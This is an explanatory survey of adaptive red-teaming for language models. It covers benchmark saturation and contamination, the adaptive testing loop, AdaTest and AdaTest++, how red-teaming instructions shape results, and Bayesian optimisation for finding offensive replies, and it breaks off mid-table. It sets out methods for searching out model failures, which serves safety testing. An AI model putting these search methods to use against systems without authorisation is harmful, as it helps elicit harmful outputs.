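# Adaptive and active red-teaming of large language models: choosing the next test from earlier results

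## Fixed benchmarks, adaptive tests and the search for the worst case

Red-teaming a large language model means deliberately searching for inputs that make it fail, for example by producing insults, revealing private data or giving instructions for a crime. The model under test is called the target model. A test case is one input to the target model together with a rule for judging the response, and the resulting pass or fail is a label. People supply some labels, but more often a program does, usually a second language model or a classifier. This program is usually called the judge. Every query and label takes time or money, so a tester has a limited budget and must choose which test cases to run. In adaptive testing, earlier results influence which test cases come next. A static benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that every model receives in full.

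### What fixed questions are good for, and where they fail

Static benchmarks are good for comparing models. Two models answer the same questions and the same rule marks both, so the gap between their average scores reflects the difference between the models plus some sampling noise. Red-teaming results seldom allow such a comparison. Their usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as having produced a failure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat that rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attackers start from and what conditions they work under. If one team allows a single attempt per request and another draws fifty responses and keeps the most harmful, the two rates estimate different quantities, and a larger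 sample would not make them comparable. A static benchmark removes most of this problem by holding the requests, the conditions and the marking rule constant, though the marking rule may still be a bad one.

A drawback of fixed benchmarks is that much of the testing budget goes on questions whose answers are predictable. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) analysed six safety benchmarks, one of which consists of 1,000 adversarial dialogues from the collection published with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022). Of 77 models, 67 now handle more than 95% of those dialogues safely. Only the items on which models disagree help to rank them, and sets like this contain few of them. An item that every model passes can still reveal the return of an old failure, but it is almost no help in distinguishing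 current models.

A benchmark has saturated when the top models bunch together like this. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks in their "high" or "very high" saturation classes. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the uncertainty of the scores. The exact count deserves some caution, because the index is calculated as if a test of *n* questions had only √*n*. On a 10,000-question benchmark with scores near 90%, a gap of 2.5 points therefore counts as high saturation, although by the ordinary calculation it is about six standard errors wide. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full *n*, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same class. Their finding that larger test sets saturate less looks more reliable. They also found no sign that keeping the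 questions private prevents saturation, but the evidence is thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation can also be a good sign, because sometimes the models have mastered the task.

Models have sometimes seen a fixed benchmark's answers before they are tested on it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, and developers used to report results on it for almost every new model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. OpenAI checked this with an adaptive test, in which a language model questioned each target over 15 turns and changed its approach based on earlier responses. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that one of its models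 often failed, and found that 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions. It recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which pass rates rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken, which would mean that a model passing 80.3% had passed some of the broken ones. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

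Adaptive testing solves only some of these problems. Choosing items based on earlier results reduces the number of uninformative items used, and writing new items during the test makes memorised answers less useful. Neither corrects a faulty marking rule, and a search for failures may make its effects worse, because the search counts a test case that wrongly fails good answers as a real failure.

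### The adaptive loop

Most adaptive methods are variations on one procedure. The tester starts with a pool of candidate test cases and then does the following.

1. Run a few test cases, usually random ones, and label the responses.
2. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap model that predicts from those labels how the target will do on the rest of the pool.
3. Give every remaining candidate a score with an acquisition function, a formula for how useful it would be to run or label that test case next.
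4. Run and label the best-scoring candidate, or a small batch of them.
5. Add the new labels to the old ones, update the surrogate, and return to step 3.
6. Stop when the budget is spent.

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a loop of this kind to search for offensive replies. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a loop with the same structure to estimate a model's average error. The two differ mainly in the acquisition function. Adaptive exams for people work similarly, and *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) likens them to a binary search. A candidate who answers a question of difficulty 0.6 correctly and misses one of difficulty 0.8 should next get a question of intermediate difficulty. Candidates see different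 questions, but their scores remain comparable because the scoring accounts for each question's difficulty.

All of this depends on the surrogate, which can predict results only if similar test cases behave similarly. If failures were scattered randomly through the pool, the existing labels would not help predict the results of the remaining candidates, and the loop would do no better than random sampling. The advantage over random sampling also shrinks as the budget grows. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann et al., 2025) reports that choosing items for each model reduced mean rank distance, a measure of ranking error, by 9.9 compared with random choice when the budget was 10 items, and by 0.8 when it was 500.

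### An average, a collection or a maximum

Which test cases are "useful" in step 3 depends on what the tester wants to know. A language model samples its responses, so the same input can pass once and fail the next time. The target model therefore fails on input *x* with some probability, written *p*(*x*).

A tester who wants to know how often the model fails is estimating an average:

failure rate = E[*p*(*x*)], for inputs *x* drawn from a distribution *D*

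This formula gives the mean failure probability over a stated population of inputs, such as the questions that customers ask. Berrada and colleagues state their target as an expected loss, which becomes the same formula when the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

A tester who wants to know the ways in which the model fails is after a collection, which is the goal of discovery:

choose a set *T* of at most *B* test cases that maximises the number of different failure modes found in *T*

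Here *B* is the budget, and a failure mode is a recurring kind of failure that many test cases share. Researchers have no agreed way to count failure modes, so they use substitutes that a computer can measure. Lee and colleagues aim to find as many failing test cases as possible within the query budget, while capping how much the wording of those cases overlaps.

A tester who wants to know how bad things can get is looking for a maximum:

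worst case = max *p*(*x*), over all inputs *x* that the tester considers possible

If some failures are much more serious than others, a severity score can replace *p*(*x*). In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a version limited to *n* queries drawn from actual use, and call it the worst-query risk.

Different goals can call for different tests even when the tester has the same pool of candidates and the same labels. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) derives the best choices for two goals in a general setting unrelated to language models. If the goal is to find as many members of a class as possible, the best last query is the candidate most likely to be a member. If the goal is to estimate how many members there are, the best last query is the one expected to reduce uncertainty about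 the total the most. That candidate may well be unlikely to be a member, provided that it represents a large group about which little is known.

Engineers who test self-driving cars and aircraft systems make a related distinction. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Optimisation and reinforcement learning suit the searches, while estimating the probability of a rare failure calls for importance sampling, which samples the dangerous region more often and then corrects for the oversampling. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises failure-seeking methods because they tend to settle on a single failure, either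 the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

Red-teamers look for failures to repair and for the worst a model can do. For the gravest harms, a single successful attack is too many. An average failure rate can hide both individual failures and the worst case. A behaviour that appears in one response in a million has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million queries. Jones and colleagues note that typical test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The average over a red-teamer's own attempts doesn't measure the model's failure rate either, because the red-teamer chose attempts that seemed likely to work.

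### A worked example

Suppose that a pool of 1,000 test cases contains 10 failures, all within one group of 20 similar cases, such as 20 phrasings of one request, and that only 100 cases can be run. A random sample of 100 finds one of the ten failures on average. The probability of a clean result, meaning that the sample contains no failures, is (900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991), or about 35%.

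The tester could instead draw at random only until the first failure appears, and then test the other 19 members of that failure's group. If the first failure appears within 81 draws, which happens about 57% of the time, the budget covers the whole group and the tester finds all ten failures. If one of the ten is far more serious than the others, this tester finds it at least 57% of the time, compared with 10% for a random sample of 100.

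Following up does not reduce the 35% chance of missing every failure, however, because the tester draws at random until the first failure appears. Using the similarity between test cases from the start would help. If the whole pool consists of fifty such groups and the tester draws two cases from each, that chance falls to (10/20) × (9/19), or about 24%.

Adaptive testing also makes the simple average a biased estimate of the pool's failure rate. Suppose the first failure comes on test 60 and the tester then runs all 19 neighbours, nine of which also fail. That makes ten failures in 79 tests, or 12.7%, when the true rate in the pool is 1%. To estimate the true rate, the tester has to reweight the results to correct for how the tests were chosen.

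### Exploration and exploitation

Exploitation means testing inputs similar to one that has already caused a failure, since these are likely to cause failures too. Exploration means testing kinds of input about which little is known. Testers have to balance the two, because too much exploitation finds the same failure over and over, and too much exploration amounts to random sampling.

Garnett and colleagues give a small example in which the greedy choice is wrong. Two test cases are known to share a label. With probability 0.2 both are failures, and otherwise neither is (the numbers here are illustrative). A third, unrelated case fails with probability 0.3. The tester has two queries. The greedy choice is to begin with the third case, which reveals nothing about the pair, so the expected total is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 failures. If the tester begins with one of the pair instead, a failure guarantees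 a second one, and after a pass the tester can still try the third case. The expected total is then 2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64. Garnett and colleagues prove that in some pools a policy that looks further ahead can beat a more short-sighted one by an arbitrarily large factor. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, so practical methods look only a few steps ahead or rely on simpler methods. Lee and colleagues, for instance, set aside part of the budget for random test cases at the start.

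### Red-teaming in 2022

Two projects from 2022 set the pattern for red-teaming language models at scale. Such work is only partly brute force, although later accounts sometimes describe it that way.

Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, recruited 324 crowdworkers who made 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes and types. At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and continued from the more harmful one. Workers therefore adapted constantly within a conversation, and some reused a template across conversations, mostly to complete more paid tasks. But the paper describes no rule for choosing the next attack from earlier results, and the workers chose their own topics. The experiment also gave a good reason not to rely on static tests. Earlier work with fixed prompts had favoured a simple safety measure, which places example dialogues before the conversation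 to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. Against human attackers, Ganguli and colleagues found no discernible difference between models with this measure and plain models. They suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than the attackers.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, replaced the crowdworkers with a language model. It wrote 500,000 questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier judged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) offensive. The model wrote each of these questions without using the results of earlier ones, but three further methods did use them. The first placed earlier questions in the prompt for new ones, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. The second trained the question-writing model on questions that had drawn such replies, and the third then used reinforcement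 learning, rewarding the model for each offensive reply it provoked.

Reinforcement learning pushed the failure rate above 40%, but it exploited one kind of question and explored too little. In that run, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variants of asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The training had included a penalty to discourage this kind of collapse. Stronger penalties kept the questions more varied but produced fewer failures.

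Red-teaming methods could already use feedback in 2022, but only after many queries. Lee and colleagues criticize earlier red-teaming in general as brute force, and they make a more specific point about Perez and colleagues, whose feedback methods first need the target's response to every question in the pool. With this pool, that meant half a million queries before the first result could influence a new question.

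## AdaTest: people steering a language model that writes tests

AdaTest is a tool for finding failures in language models. Ribeiro and Lundberg developed it at Microsoft to improve on two older approaches in which people had to think up the tests themselves (*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, 2022). In AdaTest, one language model writes tests in batches, and a person decides which to keep. The kept tests shape the next batch, so feedback arrives after about a hundred queries, far sooner than in the experiments of Perez and colleagues.

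### Tests written by people

One of the older approaches asks people to fool a model while it responds to them. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) did this for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a second sentence is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Crowdworkers received a passage and one of these labels, and tried to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would label incorrectly. After each attempt, they saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people checked each sentence that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. Nie and colleagues then trained a stronger model on the results and started again. Over three rounds, the share of sentences confirmed to have fooled the model fell from 18.3% to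 8.6%, and the mean number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

*Dynabench* (2021) turned this procedure into a public web platform with four tasks, including hate speech detection. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues argued in the paper that the worst case is much more interesting than the average one, because critical systems have to cope with it. The method is expensive. An example in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 in two ordinary datasets for the same task. The price tends to rise as models improve, because more attempts fail.

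The other approach is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues borrowed from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a place name, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding an insult to a customer's message should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. Templates with blanks turn one idea into hundreds of test cases. Three commercial sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral, failed at least 90% of the cases with a negation at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

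Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 practitioners two hours each to test a model. Those with no guidance found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those with both the list and the templates found 6.2. Most of the gain came from the list. However, CheckList does not use earlier results to choose later tests, and a model can pass only because the tester's templates miss the phrasings it fails on.

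### The objection to tests aimed at one model

Tests that people collect by fooling one model may be a poor measure of other models. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that such tests leave out skills that model has already mastered, and that another model can score well on them by making different errors rather than fewer. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of inputs and their failures are unrelated. On a test set made up entirely of the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 90%.

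There is some evidence that this happens. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, mainly studied an automatic filter that removes from an existing dataset the examples that are easy for a reference model. Across 18 models and four datasets, the filter lowered almost all scores. But nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same base model, and the filter tended to keep examples whose correct label human annotators disagreed about. The evidence is weaker for tests written by people. On the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, the model that the workers had tried to fool scored well below chance, while most others scored at about chance. This comparison covered only two reference models, and Phang and colleagues do not draw a strong conclusion from it.

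Nie and colleagues defend the method by noting that, from the second round onwards, the workers faced a model chosen at random from a group, and that the whole group did badly. The workers had therefore found more than the quirks of a single trained copy. But all the models in the group had the same architecture, so this result is compatible with what Phang and colleagues found. Kiela and colleagues recommend using several architectures at once, keeping the tests from old rounds, and running ordinary test sets alongside the adversarial ones. They concede that these steps don't guarantee a fair test of future models.

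Two experiments on training data bear on a related worry, that people trying to fool a model write a distorted version of the task. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets, but worse on a varied collection of other test sets. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few, so they ran twenty, updating the model after each. On a test set that experts had written without a model to fool, training on these examples led to 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary ones, although ordinary examples had given better results for the first four rounds. A long campaign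 may therefore cover the task much better than a short one, but the experiment used only ten passages, and good training data does not necessarily make a fair test.

The objection that the tests are unfair to the model they target matters most for leaderboards. The unfairness is not a problem for a developer who wants to repair one model, and Ribeiro and Lundberg designed AdaTest for that purpose.

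### How AdaTest chooses the next test

A test in AdaTest consists of an input and an expectation about the output, for example that a sentiment classifier should not call "I am a racial minority" negative. Each test has a failure score calculated from the target's output, here the classifier's confidence in the label "negative". The tests are organized in a tree of topics and subtopics, like folders on a computer.

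In each round, the program puts about seven tests from the current topic into a prompt. It selects mainly for high failure scores, but also for variety and with some randomness. It tends to put the highest-scoring tests last, because the end of a prompt has more influence on what the language model writes. The model, GPT-3 in the experiments, writes 25 to 150 new tests. The program runs them all on the target and sorts them by failure score. The person usually looks only at the top few, accepts the valid ones and files them under the current topic or a new subtopic. The accepted tests can then appear in the next prompt.

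Unlike the general adaptive loop, AdaTest has no surrogate model. It can run every candidate, so it doesn't need to predict which ones will fail. But the person can review only some of them, so AdaTest uses the failure score to choose which ones to show.

Ribeiro and Lundberg demonstrate the procedure on Microsoft's sentiment classifier. They began with CheckList tests about sensitive subjects, all of which the classifier had passed. The first batch of suggestions included "I am a racial minority" and "I am tired of being silenced", both with the expectation that the label should not be negative. The classifier labeled both negative, which was wrong for the first sentence but right for the second, so the second test was faulty. Sorting by failure score brings faulty tests like this to the top along with the genuine failures. Unless a person rejected them, the program would put them in the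 next prompt and generate more like them.

Repeated rounds move towards failures even if the person starts with tests that the target passes easily. One participant in a user study accepted a series of suggested negative restaurant reviews. The classifier's confidence that the review was positive was 0 for "This is not good" and 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good". It rose to 0.6 when the dish was Thai escargot, and to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". The language model that wrote these reviews had no access to the classifier's inner workings. It produced variations on the examples in its prompt. Some happened to bring the classifier closer to failing than the originals had, and those became the examples for the next round.

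The search depends on a graded score. If the program had recorded only pass or fail, the first two reviews would have scored the same, and there would have been no reason to start from the second. AdaTest also accepts pass-or-fail scores, but it then can't rank the passing tests by how close they came to failing.

This kind of climbing is exploitation, while exploration comes mostly from the topic tree. When a suggested test may reveal a new kind of problem, the person can open a subtopic for it. If the subtopic is empty, the program fills the prompt with tests from neighbouring topics.

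A finished tree can serve as a starting point for testing another model, but using it unchanged to compare models raises the fairness objection again. When Ribeiro and Lundberg ran their small tree on Google's sentiment classifier, most topics exposed failures immediately, but the immigration topic exposed none until they ran one more round of suggestions. They added the new failures to the topic and tried it on Amazon's classifier, which passed every test. One more round again found related failures. Anyone comparing the three products with the fixed tree would have wrongly concluded that Amazon's had no trouble with statements about immigration.

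### Fixing a failure and testing again

AdaTest also has an outer loop for repairs. The developer trains the target further on the tests it failed, mixed with some of its original training data, and then runs the testing loop again. The second run is necessary because the target has now been trained on the old tests and may have learned to pass only those.

Retesting is also necessary because repairs can overshoot. In the paper's example, an open-source sentiment model labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After training on these failures, it passed the tests, but a new run of the testing loop showed that it now labelled almost every statement about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". The model had learned a shortcut that the first set of tests did not penalise. A second repair, with both kinds of statement in the training data, corrected both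 errors. Microsoft adds in its own account of the work that another shortcut could remain.

Ribeiro and Lundberg tested the outer loop on two models, one for sentiment and one that decides whether two questions have the same meaning. They repaired six topics in each model, using either 50 examples from CheckList templates or about 50 AdaTest tests per topic, collected over three or four rounds. The CheckList repairs often broke topics that had worked before, while the AdaTest repairs rarely did. On a harder outside dataset of question pairs, accuracy was 44.4% before repair, 32.9% after the CheckList repairs and 53.8% after the AdaTest repairs. The greater variety of the AdaTest examples may explain part of the difference. The repeated retesting probably matters too, because models trained only on the first round of AdaTest examples also tended to break other topics.

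### How many more failures people found

The main evidence that AdaTest finds failures faster comes from two user studies. In one, ten people with a background in machine learning tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early language model used here to suggest the next word of a text. Each person did eight tasks of eight minutes each, some with AdaTest and some with a version of CheckList that had a matching interface and showed the model's scores immediately. Every task began with four tests that the model passed. After Ribeiro and Lundberg removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, the number of failures found per minute was about five times as high with AdaTest as with CheckList.

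CheckList had found error rates of 4% and 0% for the same classifier on two of the topics. The classifier did fail on these topics, but the failures depended on small differences in wording. For example, it correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral. People who have to write every variation themselves seldom try enough of them to notice such failures.

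In the other study, 24 people with no technical background, half self-described progressives and half conservatives, tested a commercial toxicity detector. They looked for acceptable political statements that the detector would wrongly flag as toxic, and found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with an improved version of the Dynabench interface. However, everyone used the Dynabench-style tool first, for five minutes, and then AdaTest for ten, so they had learned something about the detector before they started using AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that this learning could explain a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as fast.

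Each participant tested statements from both political sides, role-playing the side they did not belong to. Six other people then judged whether they could imagine posting the statements written for their own side. They accepted statements by members of that side about twice as often as statements by role-players. This is a problem for any test of whether a system treats a group fairly. If nobody in the group would write a statement, the detector's mistake on it harms nobody, but the tester still counts it as a failure.

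Both studies measured speed over a few minutes, on topics the researchers had chosen, and do not show how much of the range of possible failures the participants covered. A smaller test gives some indication of variety. One bilingual speaker split 20 minutes between the two tools, looking for wrong genders in a commercial translation system. Without AdaTest, this person tried combinations of 15 subjects and 11 predicates, all related to families and professions, and found 4 errors. With AdaTest, the same person found 32 errors, involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates.

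### What the person adds, and what nobody looks at

In AdaTest, a person decides which expectations are correct and which failures are worth pursuing. A language model can imitate both decisions, but in 2022 its proposals were often invalid. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) still calls human input indispensable, on the grounds that automatic methods have limited creativity and coverage. Auditor agents such as Petri have since taken over much of the person's role during a test, though people still choose what the agents look for.

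The person's choices also limit the search. AdaTest proposes variations on tests the person has accepted, in topics the person has opened, so a failure in a topic that nobody opens will probably stay hidden. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, thought that AdaTest gave people too little control over the search, because they could steer it only through the examples they accepted and could not see what kind of similarity the language model was using. Their version, AdaTest++, lets the person ask for tests in plain words. It keeps the topic tree in view, with the number of passes and failures in each topic, and adds a "Not sure" label for tests whose right answer is unclear. It also offers ready-made requests based on the strategies of six experts the researchers had observed. One of these asks the language model to list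 the kinds of test in a subject area, which can suggest topics the person would not have thought of.

Six employees of a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier and three tested a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. They found 0.83 failures per minute, within the range of 0.6 to 2 from the AdaTest studies. This rate doesn't show that AdaTest++ made the search faster, but its users had a harder task, because participants in the AdaTest studies were given a specific topic and starting tests.

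Participants' findings differed greatly. They created 27 topics, of which only two overlapped. Some of this is probably due to how people name and divide topics, and those testing the classifier could choose among 13 areas that the researchers had set up. Still, the lists should have had more in common if half an hour had been enough to find most of the failures. Chance also played a part, as when one participant tested the bot on arithmetic because a child's maths textbook was lying nearby.

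Rastogi and colleagues also saw participants look only for evidence that supported their suspicions, which may give testers a wrong idea of what causes the failures they find. Two people who thought the bot was bad at arithmetic did not save the questions it answered correctly. Another asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but never tried unbiased sentences about them, which would have shown whether merely mentioning the group caused the error.

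A newer tool, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), tries to widen the search by having red-teamers describe a persona. The system then generates prompts from that persona, which the red-teamers can edit. Eleven professionals who red-team AI systems tried it. The AdaTest result on role-play is a reason for caution, since a persona also stands in for people who are not taking part.

### How instructions shape the search

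Testers usually start from instructions written by someone else, which narrow the search before the first test. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found that their instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, such as length, the range of harms covered and whether they defined harm. One exercise asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others gave detailed categories.

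To measure the effect, they took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy), each at three levels of detail. A second copy of the same model, acting as the red-teamer, wrote 100 attacks for each of the 45 versions and used them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. No people took part, so the results show how instructions affect an automated attacker and only suggest how they might affect human ones.

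Naming the harm more precisely did not have a consistent effect. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the attack success rate fell as the instructions became more specific, from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy. For psychological harm, it was 20.7% with the broadest wording, 16.0% with the intermediate wording and 22.7% with the most specific. Instructions that contained examples had a success rate of 21.7%, against 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a lower rate than those that did not, 15.1% against 18.7%. Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove the examples and definitions themselves. Each of the five original texts either had them or lacked them, so any other difference between the texts could be responsible for these two results.

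Feffer and colleagues conclude that the kind of harm named in the instructions matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. In their statistical model, a typical change of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target by 1.31. Both figures are rough because the study covered only three kinds of harm and five targets. The properties of the instructions that they measured explain only about 6% of the variation in results. Whatever the exact size of the effect, if the instructions never mention a kind of harm, finding none of it is weak evidence that the model is safe in that respect. Feffer and colleagues recommend that red-teamers publish their instructions or, where that would be risky, describe them along the thirteen dimensions. For a tool like AdaTest, the equivalent would be to publish the starting tests and the topic tree, including the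 topics in which no test failed.

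## Bayesian red teaming: choosing the next test from a statistical model of failure

AdaTest runs every test it writes, but when queries are slow or expensive, a tester has to predict which inputs will fail before running them. Bayesian red teaming, a method from Lee and colleagues, does this with a statistical model and is one of the clearest examples of the general adaptive loop. In 2023 they tried it on GPT-3, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and several chatbots, including BlenderBot-3B. Those systems are now obsolete, so the failure rates don't describe current ones, but the selection rule does not depend on the systems tested. A 2026 system from Google DeepMind uses the same kind of statistical model.

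### Predicting scores for untested inputs

The tester starts with a large pool of inputs taken from human conversations or generated by a language model. A classifier scores each response from −1 to 1, and a score above 0 counts as a failure.

To compare inputs, Lee and colleagues use a small language model that turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The researchers then fit a Gaussian process to the scores of the inputs tested so far. For every untested input, the process gives a predicted score and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.

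Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, explains the assumption behind this. Before any testing, the scores of all the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and the closer two inputs are, the more strongly their scores correlate. A test result therefore changes the predictions for similar inputs a lot and the others hardly at all. After a single test with score *y*, the prediction for another input *x* is:

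μ(*x*) = *m* + *r*(*y* − *m*)

σ²(*x*) = *s*²(1 − *r*²)

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation assumed before testing, and *r* is the correlation between the two inputs. Suppose that *m* is −0.5, *s* is 0.4 and the test scored 0.3, a failure. For a close neighbour with *r* = 0.9, the predicted score rises to 0.22 and the standard deviation falls to 0.17. For a distant input with *r* = 0.1, the prediction is −0.42 and the standard deviation stays at almost 0.4. With many results, the same calculation uses matrices:

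μ(*x*) = *m* + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**y** − *m*)

σ²(*x*) = *s*² − **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**k**

**K** contains the covariances among the tested inputs, **k** the covariances between *x* and each of them, and **y** their scores.

Inverting **K** takes time that grows with the cube of the number of results, so Lee and colleagues fit the process to at most 1,000 past tests, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. The length of the embeddings is a harder problem. Frazier writes that most successful applications involve 20 dimensions or fewer, and sentence embeddings have hundreds. Choosing only from a pool avoids searching that whole space, but the process still has to learn from at most 1,000 results which of the hundreds of dimensions matter.

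### Expected improvement

The next step is to turn these predictions into a choice. Lee and colleagues start from expected improvement, the most common acquisition function in this field. Let *f*\* be the highest score found so far, which here means the worst behaviour. If the next input scores higher, the improvement is the difference, and otherwise it is zero. Expected improvement is the average over all the scores the input might get:

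EI(*x*) = E[max(*f*(*x*) − *f*\*, 0)]

Because the prediction is a normal distribution, this average has an exact formula:

EI(*x*) = (μ − *f*\*)Φ(*z*) + σφ(*z*), where *z* = (μ − *f*\*)/σ

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*.

Suppose the best score so far is 0.3. Candidate A has a predicted score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so *z* = −1 and its expected improvement is −0.1 × 0.159 + 0.1 × 0.242, or about 0.008. Candidate B has a predicted score of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so *z* = −0.6 and its expected improvement is −0.3 × 0.274 + 0.5 × 0.333, or about 0.084. B's expected improvement is about ten times A's, despite its lower predicted score, because its score is much more uncertain. B has a 27% chance of beating 0.3, compared with 16% for A, and could beat 0.3 by a much larger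 margin.

This rule suits a search for the single worst case. Lee and colleagues want many failures, so they cap *f*\* at 0, the threshold for a failure. Until the first failure turns up, a candidate has to improve on the nearest miss, which moves the search towards the threshold. After that, a candidate only has to cross the threshold. If 0 replaces 0.3 in the example, A and B nearly tie, with expected improvements of 0.201 and 0.199. According to the model, A is 98% likely to fail and B only 50%, but B might fail much more badly. The modified rule still gives some weight to severity, so it will sometimes choose an uncertain failure over a near-certain one.

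### Keeping the failures varied

Lee and colleagues have two ways of keeping the search from finding the same failure over and over.

The first is a penalty for similarity to failures already found. They measure similarity with BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts how many words and short word sequences in a text also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU applies it within a single set: it compares each text with all the others and averages the results, so a lower value means less repetition. The search then maximises

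*f*(*x*) − λ × Self-BLEU(failures found so far, plus *x*)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A computer can calculate the overlap without querying the target, so the penalty simply lowers each prediction by a known amount and leaves its uncertainty unchanged.

After each batch of tests, the program adjusts the weight λ based on the Self-BLEU of the failures found so far, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. If the score exceeds a chosen limit, λ rises by 1%, and if the score is more than one point below the limit, λ falls by about 1%. Lee and colleagues compared this method with a range of fixed weights. It stayed within the limit and found about as many failures as fixed weights that gave similar variety.

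The second way is to vary the inputs within each batch. The program tests ten inputs at a time, and the ten best candidates might be ten phrasings of the same question. It therefore takes the 200 candidates with the highest expected improvement, puts the best one in the batch, and adds nine more one by one, each time choosing the candidate that maximises the determinant of the batch's covariance matrix. For two candidates with the same variance *s*² and correlation *r*, the determinant is *s*⁴(1 − *r*²), which is close to zero for near-duplicates and largest for candidates whose scores are uncertain and uncorrelated.

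### Editing the pool

A second version of the method also changes up to three words of an input before testing it. This creates far too many possible test cases to score them all, so Lee and colleagues use two Gaussian processes. One predicts the highest score that editing each input in the pool could produce, and the program uses these predictions to select inputs. The other predicts the scores of particular edited texts and guides the choice of words. On one pool, a run of 20,000 queries on a single graphics processor took 13 hours with editing and 3 hours without.

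### How many failures the search found

Lee and colleagues used pools of between 63,000 and a million inputs. In the main experiments, each method could make 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B. They compared their method with random choice, with a simple ranking that tests the most offensive inputs first regardless of the target's responses, and with two methods from Perez and colleagues that use earlier failures to write new test cases. The table shows the percentage of queries that the classifier counted as failures. In both Bayesian columns, the Gaussian process receives a score for the input's own offensiveness as well as its embedding.

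| Pool | Inputs | Random | Most offensive first | Better of the two writing methods | Bayesian, pool only | Bayesian, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written by Bloom, a language model | 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 41.2 |
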